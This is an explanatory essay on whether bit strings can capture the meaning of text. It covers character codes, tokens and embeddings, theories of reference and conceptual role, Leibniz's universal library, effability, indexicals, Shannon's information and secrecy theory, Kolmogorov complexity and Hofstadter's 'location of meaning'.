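# Can bit strings capture the meaning of text? The symbol grounding problem and AI systems that reason over stored representations

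## What it means to encode a text, and what "meaning" can mean

A bit string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Computers store everything in this form, including text, photographs, databases, and the language models behind chatbots. Recovering the words of a text from its bit string is routine. It is much less settled whether the string also captures the text's meaning, a question that philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have debated under several names.

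*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) traces the modern argument to early artificial intelligence and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 proposal that intelligence consists of operations on symbol structures. Two well-known challenges followed. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a person answers Chinese questions from a rule book without knowing Chinese. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) asks how symbols could mean anything without an outside interpreter. Language models revived the debate. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of researchers who build software for human language, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It adds that the dispute is partly about words, which is a good reason to define the terms first.

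### One sentence, stored five ways

An encoding is a rule that turns texts, or anything else, into bit strings so that different items get different strings. A decoder is a rule, program or reader that turns a string back into what it encodes.

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." On the page it is a row of 23 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. To store it, a machine needs a number for each character. ASCII, the standard table for plain English text, gives "c" the number 99, "a" the number 97 and "t" the number 116. With eight binary digits for each number, the word "cat" becomes

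01100011 01100001 01110100

The gaps are there to make the bits easier for people to read. The machine stores the 24 bits in an unbroken row, and the whole sentence takes 184 bits. A decoder that uses the same table splits the row into groups of eight bits and looks up the number each group represents. A program with a different rule might read the same 24 bits as one whole number, 6,513,012.

Most language models work with larger pieces, called tokens. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones, so "highest" may become "high" and "est". Byte pair encoding, a common method that began as a data compression technique, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, cuts the same cat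 sentence into six tokens, one for each word. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, so the sentence becomes a list of six whole numbers. These numbers are arbitrary labels, and the number for "cat" need not be closer to the number for "kitten" than to the number for "carburettor". As van Duijn and colleagues put it, such a list records which words occur but not how they are related.

Embeddings restore some of those relations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image, and it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Embeddings rely on an idea from linguistics that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. An early way to build these lists was to count how often other words appeared near each word. In the textbook's illustration, "cherry" has a count of 442 for "pie" and 2 for "computer", and "strawberry"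 has a similar pattern. Newer methods learn shorter lists by training a network to predict words from their neighbours. To compare two words, a program computes the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A single embedding is "just a bunch of numbers", as Schüle puts it; only its position relative to other points is informative. Older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river had the same list. Current models compute a new list for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the embedding of "cat" takes 65,536 bits, while its spelling takes 24.

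A database can hold the sentence as a logical statement, such as sat_on(cat_1, mat_1), where sat_on names a relation and the other two labels stand for one particular cat and one particular mat. Unlike the earlier steps, this one encodes a claim the sentence makes, not its wording. Whoever enters the statement has to decide which cat it was, which the English sentence leaves open. "On the mat sat the cat" would produce the same entry, so nobody could recover the original sentence from it with certainty. The software treats cat_1 only as a label, so if an engineer replaced it with x81 everywhere, every query would return the same results under the new name.

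The last kind of storage, the weights of a language model, is the least like a record. A language model is a neural network whose weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model on up to trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Developers then usually train the model further on example instructions with answers, and on judgments about which of two answers is better.

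The probabilities multiply up into a probability for the whole sentence:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If the cat sentence is in the training text, training on it slightly changes a great many weights, and these changes mix with those from every other sentence. The trained model may well continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat", but the sentence isn't stored in any one part of the file, and prompting the model only sometimes reproduces its exact wording.

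Working AI systems combine these kinds of storage. In the arrangement van Duijn and colleagues describe, long-term knowledge is stored in the weights and changes only with more training, the text of the current conversation serves as working memory, and a surrounding program can add notes or records from outside. All of these are stored representations, meaning anything a system keeps and later reasons with, and all are encoded as bits. But a decoder can recover the exact text from the character code, only a claim without its wording from the database entry, and perhaps a tendency from the weights.

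### Four things people call meaning

Meaning is usually contrasted with form, which is the marks or symbols of a text and their order, apart from what they are about. According to Rhee, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller count any observable realization of language as form, including pixels, bytes and movements of the mouth. By this definition, the 184 bits of the cat sentence are form, and so are the ink and the sound.

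Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out. A name refers to its bearer, and "green", on a common view, refers to the green things. Reference is the easiest kind of meaning to grasp, but it is not the only kind. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can learn something from being told that they are the same. The name "Zeus" has a use even though it refers to nobody. For these reasons, most philosophers distinguish an expression's reference from its content. Speaks (2007), in the encyclopedia article *Intentionality*, describes content as something over and above reference that, on the widely accepted view, determines reference.

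Intended meaning is what a speaker wants to convey by an utterance on a particular occasion, and it can differ from what the words refer to. Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, discusses a party guest who sees a teetotaller, mistakes his drink for champagne, and says, "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight." Suppose that another man over there, whom the guest has not noticed, really is drinking champagne. The description fits this second man, and if he is miserable, the sentence is literally false. But the guest meant the teetotaller, and may be right that he is happy. A single use of the same form can therefore pick out one man through the conventional meaning of its words and another through the speaker's intention.

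The gap between what a word means and what a speaker intends is often wider than in a case of mistaken identity. Wittgenstein's builder shouts "Slab!" to his workmates and means that they should bring him one. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use this example to separate the word's conventional meaning, a slab, from what the builder intends. His workmates use context to get from the first to the second. Cheng and Cotterell count everything apart from the current utterance as context, such as who is speaking, what is happening around them, and what somebody said a minute ago.

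A speaker's intention may also determine which word she has used. "Racket" is one string of letters, with one 48-bit code, for both a piece of sports equipment and a loud noise. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) uses this example to argue that links between form and meaning are essential to telling words apart. In a sentence about someone who hit a boy with a briefcase, the briefcase may be the weapon or something the boy had with him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that the speaker's intention settles which claim she makes. The two papers disagree about whether chatbots' output has meaning, but both rely on speakers' intentions in cases like these.

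The philosopher Paul Grice went further and tried to explain all linguistic meaning this way. In Speaks's summary of his view, what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. What an expression means in a community depends in turn on what speakers mean or would mean by it. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, with no audience to influence, and that some ordinary conversation seems to lack such elaborate intentions.

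Conceptual role is the part a word or concept plays in inference, as determined by its relations to other words or concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain it using postage stamps. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as entries in an online account, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has thought through all the possible objects in advance, so the concept cannot consist of a list of referents. It consists, roughly, of a stamp's role as something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, they also changed the concept of a postage stamp. Another example is the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them. Most people who use it could say very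 little about what force ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, important for some words and not for others. Those who put reference or intention first would treat conceptual role as secondary. The choice affects how promising each kind of storage looks, because embeddings record relations between words, but a list of 4,096 numbers does not contain the things those words refer to.

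### Borrowed meaning

The ink in the printed line "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because, on the usual account, it forms a sentence in a language whose users have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) use this line in *Intentionality* to distinguish derived meaning, which users or readers give to a thing, from original meaning, which a system's states have by themselves. Human thoughts are the standard candidates for original meaning.

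The distinction still holds when some of the work is automated. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading an encyclopedia into a computer and turning its index into a question-answering program. A naive user might feel in touch with another mind, but the usual verdict is that the program is a tool and that its answers are about things only because of how people use it.

Their other example is a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, which one might say means "a quarter is here". Someone then ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa, struck from the same stock, puts it into the same state. Now the balboa is the right coin and the American quarter is the fake. The device is physically unchanged, but people now use it for a different purpose, and that changes which of its readings count as correct and which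 as mistakes.

Not everyone accepts that human minds are different in this respect. Dennett and Haugeland call the case against artifacts a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". They think the most promising approach treats mental states as representations too and denies that their aboutness is original. Speaks finds wide though far from universal agreement that the aboutness of language somehow comes from the aboutness of minds. Most recent philosophers also expect to explain the aboutness of minds by something more basic, such as a mental state's causes or biological function. If they are right, original meaning has an explanation that need not apply only to people, and it is fair to ask what else might have it.

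### Three questions

With these terms in hand, the question whether a bit string can capture meaning turns out to be three questions:

- Does a string by itself fix what it means?
- Can a learner work out the meaning from many strings?
- Does a system that processes the strings itself mean or understand anything?

The answers can differ. For example, a digital thermometer at a weather station might write eight bits to a file every hour. One afternoon it writes 00010101, which is 21 in binary. That string alone does not determine its meaning, since it could equally stand for 21 degrees, 21 per cent humidity or 21 visitors. But someone who knows about days and seasons could learn more from ten years of entries, nearly 88,000 of them. The numbers rise and fall every 24 entries, and more slowly about every 8,766, so this person would soon suspect temperature and could probably guess the scale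 from the range. Few people, though, would say that the thermometer understands the weather.

The learner's success does depend on what the learner already knows. Someone with the file but no knowledge of the world would find one cycle inside another and have no reason to call the shorter one a day. Much of the disagreement about language models is about how much prior knowledge a learner needs, and how far a large enough body of text could make up for the lack of it.

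People often treat an answer to one of the questions as an answer to another. Even if marks mean nothing without a reader, it doesn't follow that a machine that handles only marks understands nothing. A tennis player who hears the word "racket" also receives a form that fits two different words, and she understands it. The reverse inference also fails, because a book can mean a great deal to its readers without understanding anything.

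A language model is harder to classify than a book or a thermometer. Readers assume that a human author wrote a book, so they don't need to ask whether the paper understands anything. A language model composes new sentences in response to whatever someone types, and no author wrote them. Rhee points out that people can interpret its output as readily as a printed page. For Rhee, the difficult question is whether the process that generates the sentences contains anything that deserves to be called reference, even if it is inherited from the people who wrote the training text.

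## The argument that finite bit strings are enough

In 1715 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked how many different books there could be. In his essay *Apokatastasis panton* ("The restitution of all things", translated 2017), he imagines a folio volume of 10,000 pages, with 100 lines to a page and 100 letters to a line, or 100,000,000 letters in all. Since the alphabet is finite, so is the number of possible books of this length, most of them nonsense. If a history of the world for one year fits into a book of this size, then these books include every possible history of a year, true or false.

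Leibniz used an alphabet of 24 letters in an earlier draft, *De l'horison de la doctrine humaine*, written between 1693 and 1701, though the essay itself gives no figure. He counted I and J as one letter, and U and V as another. He spelled numbers out in words and ignored spaces and punctuation, because readers can usually understand old manuscripts that lack them. With 24 letters there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible strings of two letters, 13,824 of three, and 24ⁿ of n letters. For the folio volume this comes to 24 to the power 100,000,000, or about 10 to the power 138,021,124. Written out in full, that number would have about 138 million digits, too many to fit in a volume of 100 million letters.

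A single book takes about 57 megabytes to store. Each letter is one of 24, which takes log₂ 24, or about 4.585 bits, so the book's 100,000,000 letters take about 458 million bits. An ordinary phone could hold hundreds of these books, though no physical storage could hold the whole library.

Leibniz wanted to find the limit of what people can know. As Forman explains in *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence*, he reasoned that people can write all their knowledge in letters, and that nobody can grasp a truth too long to read in a lifetime. He assumed a reader who lives a thousand years and reads ten million letters a day, for a total of 3.65 trillion letters, or about two terabytes. There are only finitely many strings of that length, so people can state only finitely many truths. Rounding up, Leibniz put the limit at a 1 followed by 7.3 trillion zeros, a number he calculated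 would take 20,000 scribes about 37 years to write down. If humanity went on long enough, people would say only what others had already said, word for word.

### From a universal library to two volumes

The twentieth-century philosopher W. V. Quine reduced the universal library to two volumes. He started with books of 500,000 characters, written with about 80 different letters and marks. Morse code can represent all 80 with dots and dashes. This makes a text more than six times as long, but a text that overruns one volume can continue in another. For the same reason, the volumes can be shorter. If each holds 17 dots and dashes, there are only 2¹⁷, or 131,072, different volumes, and a reader could put together any text by laying them end to end and using some repeatedly. Shortening each volume to one character leaves only two, one containing a dot and the other a dash.

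Quine found this absurd, and thought it took the wonder out of the idea of a finite library that contains every truth. In his view, the only miracle is binary notation, in which two characters are enough to write anything.

The two volumes spell out a particular text only when someone reads them in the right order, and that order is itself a bit string as long as the coded text. Similarly, for a library like the large one, Sharpe's *All recordable human discourse is trapped in aleph-zero* (2018) constructs a catalogue number for each book and notes that the number encodes the book's entire contents, so a person who knew which book to fetch would already have the text. Sharpe also argues that a random book has no specific meaning, even if it reads well, because no author was trying to communicate anything with it.

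### Four premises

Neither Leibniz nor Quine claimed that a string holds its own meaning. To get from their counting to that conclusion, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. Every text is a finite string of characters, and a bit string can store it without loss.
2. People can put every thought into text, or at least some finite state of the thinker fixes what the thought is.
3. Wherever two meanings differ, their strings differ too.
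4. A string captures whatever somebody can recover from it.

If all four are true, a finite bit string can capture the meaning of any text and the content of any thought.

Text can provably be stored as bits without loss. If every character has its own code and all the codes are equally long, a decoder can always recover the text, as with the cat sentence. For 24 letters, five bits each are enough, since 2⁵ is 32. The proof assumes that a text consists only of its characters, which leaves out handwriting and layout. Bits can also store scans and sound recordings, but the claim that nothing is lost is then empirical. Sharpe defends it by arguing that human senses have finite limits, so above some level of detail nobody could notice a difference between a recording and the original.

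The premise about thoughts is partly empirical, because it depends on what languages can express and how brains work, and partly philosophical, because it depends on what counts as a thought. The claim that different meanings have different strings is false for many ordinary sentences, and how far one can repair it is also partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. The last premise is philosophical, because it depends on what "capture" can reasonably mean.

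### What a machine can print

In *Computability and Human Symbolic Output*, Megill and Melvin (2014) draw a conclusion about computers from the finiteness of text. They define three sets of strings. Actual symbolic output contains every string people have produced up to a given moment, including sentences, equations and musical scores. Possible symbolic output contains every string people could produce. Turing machine output contains every string a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could produce.

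They first show that the set of strings people have actually produced is always finite. At any moment, only finitely many minutes of human history have passed, and in each of them finitely many people produced finitely many strings. A finite set is always recursive, which means that an algorithm can decide whether a given string belongs to it. The algorithm compares the string with each item on a list of the set's members, and returns 1 if it finds a match and 0 if it reaches the end without one. A Turing machine could also print the list, so it could have produced everything that people have ever written.

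Possible output is almost certainly infinite, since a person could write "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 1 = 3" and so on. Megill and Melvin therefore consider one string at a time. They argue that a machine could have printed any string that people could write but never will, because the string would have been part of actual output if somebody had written it. They add that nobody will ever be able to point to a counterexample. Anyone who wrote down a string that supposedly no machine could produce would add it to the finite list of things people have written, and a machine can print that list.

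The conclusion is right, but there is a shorter argument for it. For any finite string, there is a program that contains the string and prints it, whether the string is *King Lear* or a row of random letters. One program could even print every finite string eventually by working through them in order of length. Its output would include everything people could possibly write, mixed with gibberish as in Leibniz's library. Megill and Melvin leave open the harder question of whether a program could print all the strings that people could produce and no others.

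This makes their conclusion about expert systems look too strong. They define an expert system as a machine that can reason like a human expert in one field, and they hold that one could in principle match the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss theorem for theorem. A program with a list of Gauss's theorems would match him in that sense. But someone would need the list first, and the program might be unable to prove any of the theorems or answer a question about them.

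Megill and Melvin's reply to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose has a similar weakness. Lucas and Penrose argued that for any given machine, people can see the truth of some mathematical sentence that the machine cannot prove. Megill and Melvin answer that a machine can produce any sentence a person can. The machine can print the sentence, but the dispute is over whether it can establish that the sentence is true.

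In their footnotes, Megill and Melvin set aside the question of whether strings can encode all human thoughts. They also decline to conclude that Turing machines are equal to human minds or understand the symbols they handle. Their result is about producing strings, so it doesn't support the premise about thoughts.

### Whether people can put every thought into text

The philosopher and linguist Jerrold Katz gave the most detailed defence of the view that natural languages can express every thought. His principle of effability, which Enos (2022) examines in *Philosophy and Translatability*, holds that every natural language has at least one sentence for each proposition. By a proposition Katz meant the meaning of a sentence, and he took the set of all propositions to be all the thoughts that are possible in principle. The linguist Roman Jakobson had earlier held much the same view. He thought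 that speakers who lack a word can borrow one, coin one or use a description instead, as when speakers of Chukchee, in northeast Siberia, called chalk "writing soap".

As evidence, Katz pointed out that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they want to say, and that when they can't, people blame the speaker rather than the language. He also thought it natural for creatures with such wide powers of thought to have equally wide powers of communication. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has struggled to express a thought, and that Katz had given no reason to blame the speaker every time. Enos finds that Katz gives surprisingly little argument for such a strong principle.

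Translation is one way to test effability. If every language can express every proposition, any sentence in one language should have an equivalent in every other. According to the blog post *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, nobody can prove effability but a single counterexample would refute it, and all attempts to find one have failed. Some linguists have proposed candidates, reporting, for example, that Nez Perce has no way to express "must" and that Pirahã has no word for "all". Enos considers such evidence hard to interpret because a translation might exist that nobody has thought of.

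The argument about bit strings needs only a weaker claim than Katz's principle, though, which is that each thought can be expressed in some notation. A speaker of Nez Perce doesn't have to be able to say everything that a speaker of English can. A computer can store a sentence even if it can't be translated, so a counterexample would have to be a thought that no notation can express.

Even if a thinker cannot put a thought into words, a finite state of the thinker might fix it. The usual starting point is Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which analyses how a person calculates with pencil and paper. Turing assumed that only finitely many "states of mind" matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Finitely many bits can label finitely many states, and ten bits are enough to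 give each of 1,000 states its own label. So a bit string could in principle pick out such a thought.

But Turing was describing routine calculation, and applying his assumption to grief or the taste of coffee is a large further step. A label is also useless to anyone without a table of what the labels stand for. And a thinker's internal state may not determine what the thought is about. In the drinks machine, the same physical state indicated an American quarter in the United States and a quarter-balboa in Panama.

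Leibniz did not believe that letters could express every thought. He deliberately called his limit the horizon of human doctrine rather than of human thought. In *The Horizon of Everything Human* (translated 2017), a fragment on the same theme, he restricts his claim to "enunciable propositions", those that people can state. He grants that people also have sensations, dreams and confused thoughts they cannot state, and that there are too few words for the fine differences among colours, smells, pleasures and pains.

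The essay of 1715 ends with a related contrast between theorems and truths of experience. There are only finitely many short theorems, so mathematicians who keep finding new ones must eventually turn to longer ones. Leibniz thought that truths of experience can vary without limit and still be brief. In *The Apokatastasis Essays in Context*, Forman quotes a letter in which Leibniz applies this to the repetition of history. When an age returns, it will always differ somewhat from the earlier one, but in ways that "could not be expressed in books". Two different centuries could therefore have the same written history.

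Bits can capture more than letters here because they can also store recordings. A sound file can preserve a difference between two violins that no description quite conveys. But the file does not encode the listener's experience of the sound, and Leibniz included that experience in his list of things that people cannot state.

### More truths than strings

Another objection to the premise about thoughts comes from set theory. We can list all the finite bit strings, starting with the shortest: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every string has a place in this list, so the strings are countable, meaning there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. Mathematicians call this smallest size of infinity aleph-zero.

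Georg Cantor's argument shows that sets of bit strings, unlike the strings themselves, cannot all be listed. Given any list of such sets, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, we can define a new set, D, that contains the first string, 0, exactly when S₁ does not, the second string exactly when S₂ does not, and so on. D differs from every set on the list by at least one string, so the list does not include it. There are therefore more sets of strings than there are strings.

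For each of these sets, there is a truth about whether it contains the string 0. There are therefore more truths than strings, so no single encoding can give every truth its own string. The philosopher Patrick Grim used the same reasoning to argue that there is no set of all truths. If there were such a set, there would be a separate truth about each of its subsets, and so more truths than the set contains.

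This refutes the claim that finite strings can express every truth. It would also refute effability if a proposition corresponded to each of these truths. Enos reports that Katz denied this because he identified propositions with the meanings of sentences, not with facts. Enos notes the odd consequence that some facts about numbers would then be unthinkable even in principle. This may be easier to accept if we consider how we pick out numbers in words. The decimals of π never end, but "the circumference of a circle divided by its diameter" describes it in a few words. Most real numbers have no finite description in any given notation, so nobody could single one of them out in words to think about it.

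The counting argument does not show that any text, or any thought anyone has ever had, lacks a bit string. If every thought takes at least some minimum time, people have had only finitely many thoughts, for the same reason that they have written only finitely many sentences. Sharpe adds that everything people can record is countable. If the universe contains more truths than that, he argues, the gap is between humans and the universe, not between humans and computers.

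The objection may still have some force in one kind of case. Someone holds a finger and thumb apart and says, "The fish was this long." The words are a single short string, but if possible lengths form a continuum, the speaker might be showing any of uncountably many lengths, and no encoding could give each of them its own finite string. In practice, a measurement to the nearest millimetre would satisfy anyone who wanted to know about the fish, but the words alone don't supply even that.

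### "I am here now"

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Suppose Ana types "I am here now." in Lima on Monday, and Ben types it in Oslo on Friday. In the standard character code, both sentences are the same 112 bits. Ana's is true because she is in Lima on Monday, and Ben's is true because he is in Oslo on Friday, so they have made different claims with identical strings. The premise that a difference in meaning always comes with a difference in the string is therefore false of texts taken alone.

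Forman raises this problem for Leibniz, who assumed that each string in his library has only one interpretation. The same letters can also mean different things in different languages, as with "gift", which is a present in English and poison in German. Leibniz had noticed a milder ambiguity in French, where "or" can mean gold or introduce the next step in an argument, and he thought the surrounding words usually show which. But even a long surrounding text may not reveal who "I" is. Forman partly defends Leibniz by suggesting that he cared mainly about general theorems that belong in an encyclopedia. People may say "that is a body" truly on countless occasions without adding anything to science. This defence is fair for Leibniz's purposes, but it doesn't help with letters, diaries and text messages, which are full of indexicals.

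The natural reply is to encode the context too. Sharpe's catalogue of human communication already does some of this. He imagines a number for every person who will ever live, a number for every millisecond since the big bang, and a number for every possible recording. Calling these p, m and r, he combines them into one number:

2ᵖ × 3ᵐ × 5ʳ

Any whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can work back to the three original numbers. If person 3 in millisecond 2 makes recording 1, the result is 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The scheme has no number for the place, but one could add it as a power of 7. Ana's sentence and Ben's would then have different numbers, even though their words are the same.

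With enough context the premise may well be true, but it is then about texts together with records of how people used them, and most stored text has only a partial record or none. Even knowing the speaker, time and place is not always enough. Kripke's party guest, who talks about "the man over there drinking champagne", means the man he has in mind, and a camera in the room might not show which man that is. A full record would have to include the guest's state of mind, so the reply depends on the earlier assumption that a finite state determines a thought. Experiments are needed to measure how much a learner loses when context is missing.

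A complete record may still leave something out. Suppose Ana's calendar shows that her exam starts at 15:00 on 5 May in Room 12. She can know this and still stay in the café because she hasn't realised that it is 15:00 now. The philosopher John Perry used cases like this to argue that no description without words such as "I" and "now" can replace the belief that would make her leave. Perry thought this showed something about how people hold their beliefs, not about what they believe. If he was right, a record can preserve everything Ana believes about the exam and still lack the effect that the thought "it's starting now" would have on her.

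The last premise, that a string captures whatever somebody can recover from it, needs a limit on what the reader may already know. Two people could agree that the bit 1 stands for *Hamlet*, and either could then recover the play from that bit, but only because they already had it. A reader needs only a short table of codes to recover the letters of Leibniz's 57-megabyte book, but must also know its language and something of the world it describes to recover what the book is about.

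## What a string carries without its decoder

A single bit can stand for *Hamlet* when the play is one of only two possible messages. Claude Shannon built the modern theory of information on this kind of selection. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He noted that messages often have meaning, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone line has to work for anything a caller might say, so the engineer only needs to know which messages are possible and how likely each is.

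Shannon's measure of information, entropy, uses only those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message. Two equally likely messages give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions a receiver would need to ask to find out which message the sender chose. A "yes" to a marriage proposal and a "yes" to a cup of tea both carry one bit if "no" was just as likely. A letter in English prose carries perhaps 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess it from the letters before it. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so by this measure a page of random letters contains about three times as much information as a page of *Hamlet*.

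### The same 24 bits as YES and NOT

A one-time pad is a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and that nobody uses twice. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The receiver does the same with the encrypted string and the key, and gets the message back. Suppose that somebody intercepts 24 bits and tries two keys on them, reading the results in the standard character code:

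| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted string | 11101011 | 00101001 | 10000100 |
| One key | 10110010 | 01101100 | 11010111 |
| Message under that key | 01011001 = Y | 01000101 = E | 01010011 = S |
| Another key | 10100101 | 01100110 | 11010000 |
| Message under that key | 01001110 = N | 01001111 = O | 01010100 = T |

There are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible keys, and each turns the string into a different message. One gives "cat", and most give nonsense. If all the keys are equally likely, the string provides no reason to prefer YES to NOT. Shannon called this perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), meaning that every message is as probable after someone intercepts the string as it was before. He proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. In his smallest example, with two messages and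 two keys, one key encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and the other does the reverse.

The string and the key are interchangeable here, because comparing them bit by bit gives the same result in either order. If one person holds the string and another holds the key, neither has any part of the word.

Ordinary stored text is not scrambled, but a reader still has to know a rule, the character code, to read it. Unlike a one-time pad, this code is public and treats a given letter the same way every time. That regularity lets people break some codes without knowing the rule.

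### The interpreter inside the constant

With a one-time pad, the key is as large as the message. When a decoder is small compared with the text, Kolmogorov complexity can make it seem safe to ignore the decoder and treat the content as belonging to the string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results.

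The invariance theorem concerns the choice of machine. For any two universal machines U and V, meaning machines that can each run any program in a suitable form, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To see why, suppose the shortest program for x on V is 5,000 bits long. Someone can write an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, U can print x from 25,000 bits, the interpreter followed by the program. The same interpreter works for every x, so K_U(x) is never more than 20,000 bits above K_V(x). Similarly, the length of an interpreter that makes V behave like U limits how far K_V(x) can exceed K_U(x).

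A constant of 20,000 bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a billion bits, but for a particular short string it can matter more than anything else. Suppose a machine V prints *Hamlet* when its program is the single bit 1, and otherwise works as U does on programs that begin with 0. The complexity of *Hamlet* on V is then one bit. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter that makes U behave like V has to include the play. The constant c therefore includes the bits needed to describe whatever one machine has built in and the other lacks.

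The theorem limits how much the length of a string's shortest description can vary, but that length doesn't tell us what the string means. Two strings with shortest descriptions of the same length can have nothing else in common. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" have almost the same complexity. A novel also keeps nearly the same complexity if someone replaces every letter with another according to a fixed table, although nobody could then read it without working out the table.

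*Kolmogorov meaning*, a Conscious Entities blog post about an essay by Noson Yanofsky, suggests that every meaningful string may have one correct meaning, though perhaps no computer could find it. A reader could make a string mean anything by taking it as English, French or some invented code. But if speakers give no more information than they need to, as Grice proposed, the right interpretation might be the simplest meaning that would have required this string. However, simplicity has to be measured in some language, so the simplest reading of "gift", for example, depends on whether one starts from English or German.

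### How a long text gives away its code

Longer texts are different because the key stays the same size as the text grows. In a substitution cipher, the kind found in newspaper puzzles, each letter stands for another letter throughout the text. The key is one of 26! (26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1) possible pairings, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying it takes log₂ 26!, or about 88.4 bits.

A solver can make up for not having the key because English is predictable. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English letters carry about 1.5 bits, so about 3.2 bits per letter are redundant. This means only about 2^(1.5N) of the 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters are plausible English, a fraction of about 2^(−3.2N).

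Now imagine trying all 2^88.4 keys on an encrypted text of N letters. If the wrong keys produce more or less random strings, the number of them that happen to produce plausible English is about

2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

For ten letters, this is about 10¹⁷ keys. The number falls to one when 3.2N equals 88.4, at about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance and estimated it as the size of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. For 40 letters, the chance that even one wrong key gives plausible English is roughly one in a trillion.

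Shannon assumed less redundancy, about half the maximum. But he also allowed for a short text using only part of the key, since it doesn't contain all 26 letters. He arrived at about 27 letters, which matched the practical evidence. With 30 letters there was nearly always one solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several. The textbook *Cryptography* assumes a redundancy of 75 per cent, which would give 25 letters.

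He also followed the narrowing letter by letter for the Caesar cipher, which shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed amount and so has only 26 keys. He chose a text by putting a pencil down at random in a book, and it began "creases to". After three letters, four readings were still fairly likely. After four letters, two were left, and the wrong one was more likely, by 63 per cent to 37, until the fifth letter ruled it out.

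Redundancy allows a long enough text to determine its own decoder. In a language with no redundancy, every key would yield an equally good text, so more text would never help. More text doesn't help with a one-time pad either, because each new letter adds 4.7 bits of key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy.

The calculation also assumes that the solver knows English and the type of cipher. Shannon wrote that for messages between Martian invaders, the starting probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything. He also warned against reading a solution into a text, citing the ciphers that enthusiasts claimed to have found in Shakespeare. A claimed solution deserves trust if it works on much more text than the unicity distance, and suspicion if it works on about that much or less.

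### Where the meaning is

Douglas Hofstadter discussed the same issue in a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) called "The Location of Meaning". He divided a message into a frame message, which shows that it is a message, an outer message, which shows how to decode it, and an inner message, which is what the sender wanted to convey. Someone who finds a letter in a bottle may see that it is writing and recognise the script as Japanese, but still need to know Japanese to understand the letter. Adding decoding instructions would not solve this, because the finder would have to decode those too.

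According to what Hofstadter called the jukebox theory, no message has any meaning of its own. Pressing a button on a jukebox plays a song, but the song was already in the machine. The theory holds that every message is like the button, and the decoder always supplies the meaning. A dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* describes a jukebox with several record players and only one record. One player produces the melody B-A-C-H from the record and another produces C-A-G-E. Multiplying the intervals of the first melody by three and a third and rounding to the nearest note gives the second.

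Hofstadter rejected the jukebox theory. He argued that if many kinds of intelligent beings would all recover the same thing from an object, it is reasonable to say that the object contains it. A record of Bach sent into space might have enough internal pattern for a distant civilisation to discover its structure. He doubted that this was true of a John Cage piece for twelve radios, because its interest depends on the culture around it.

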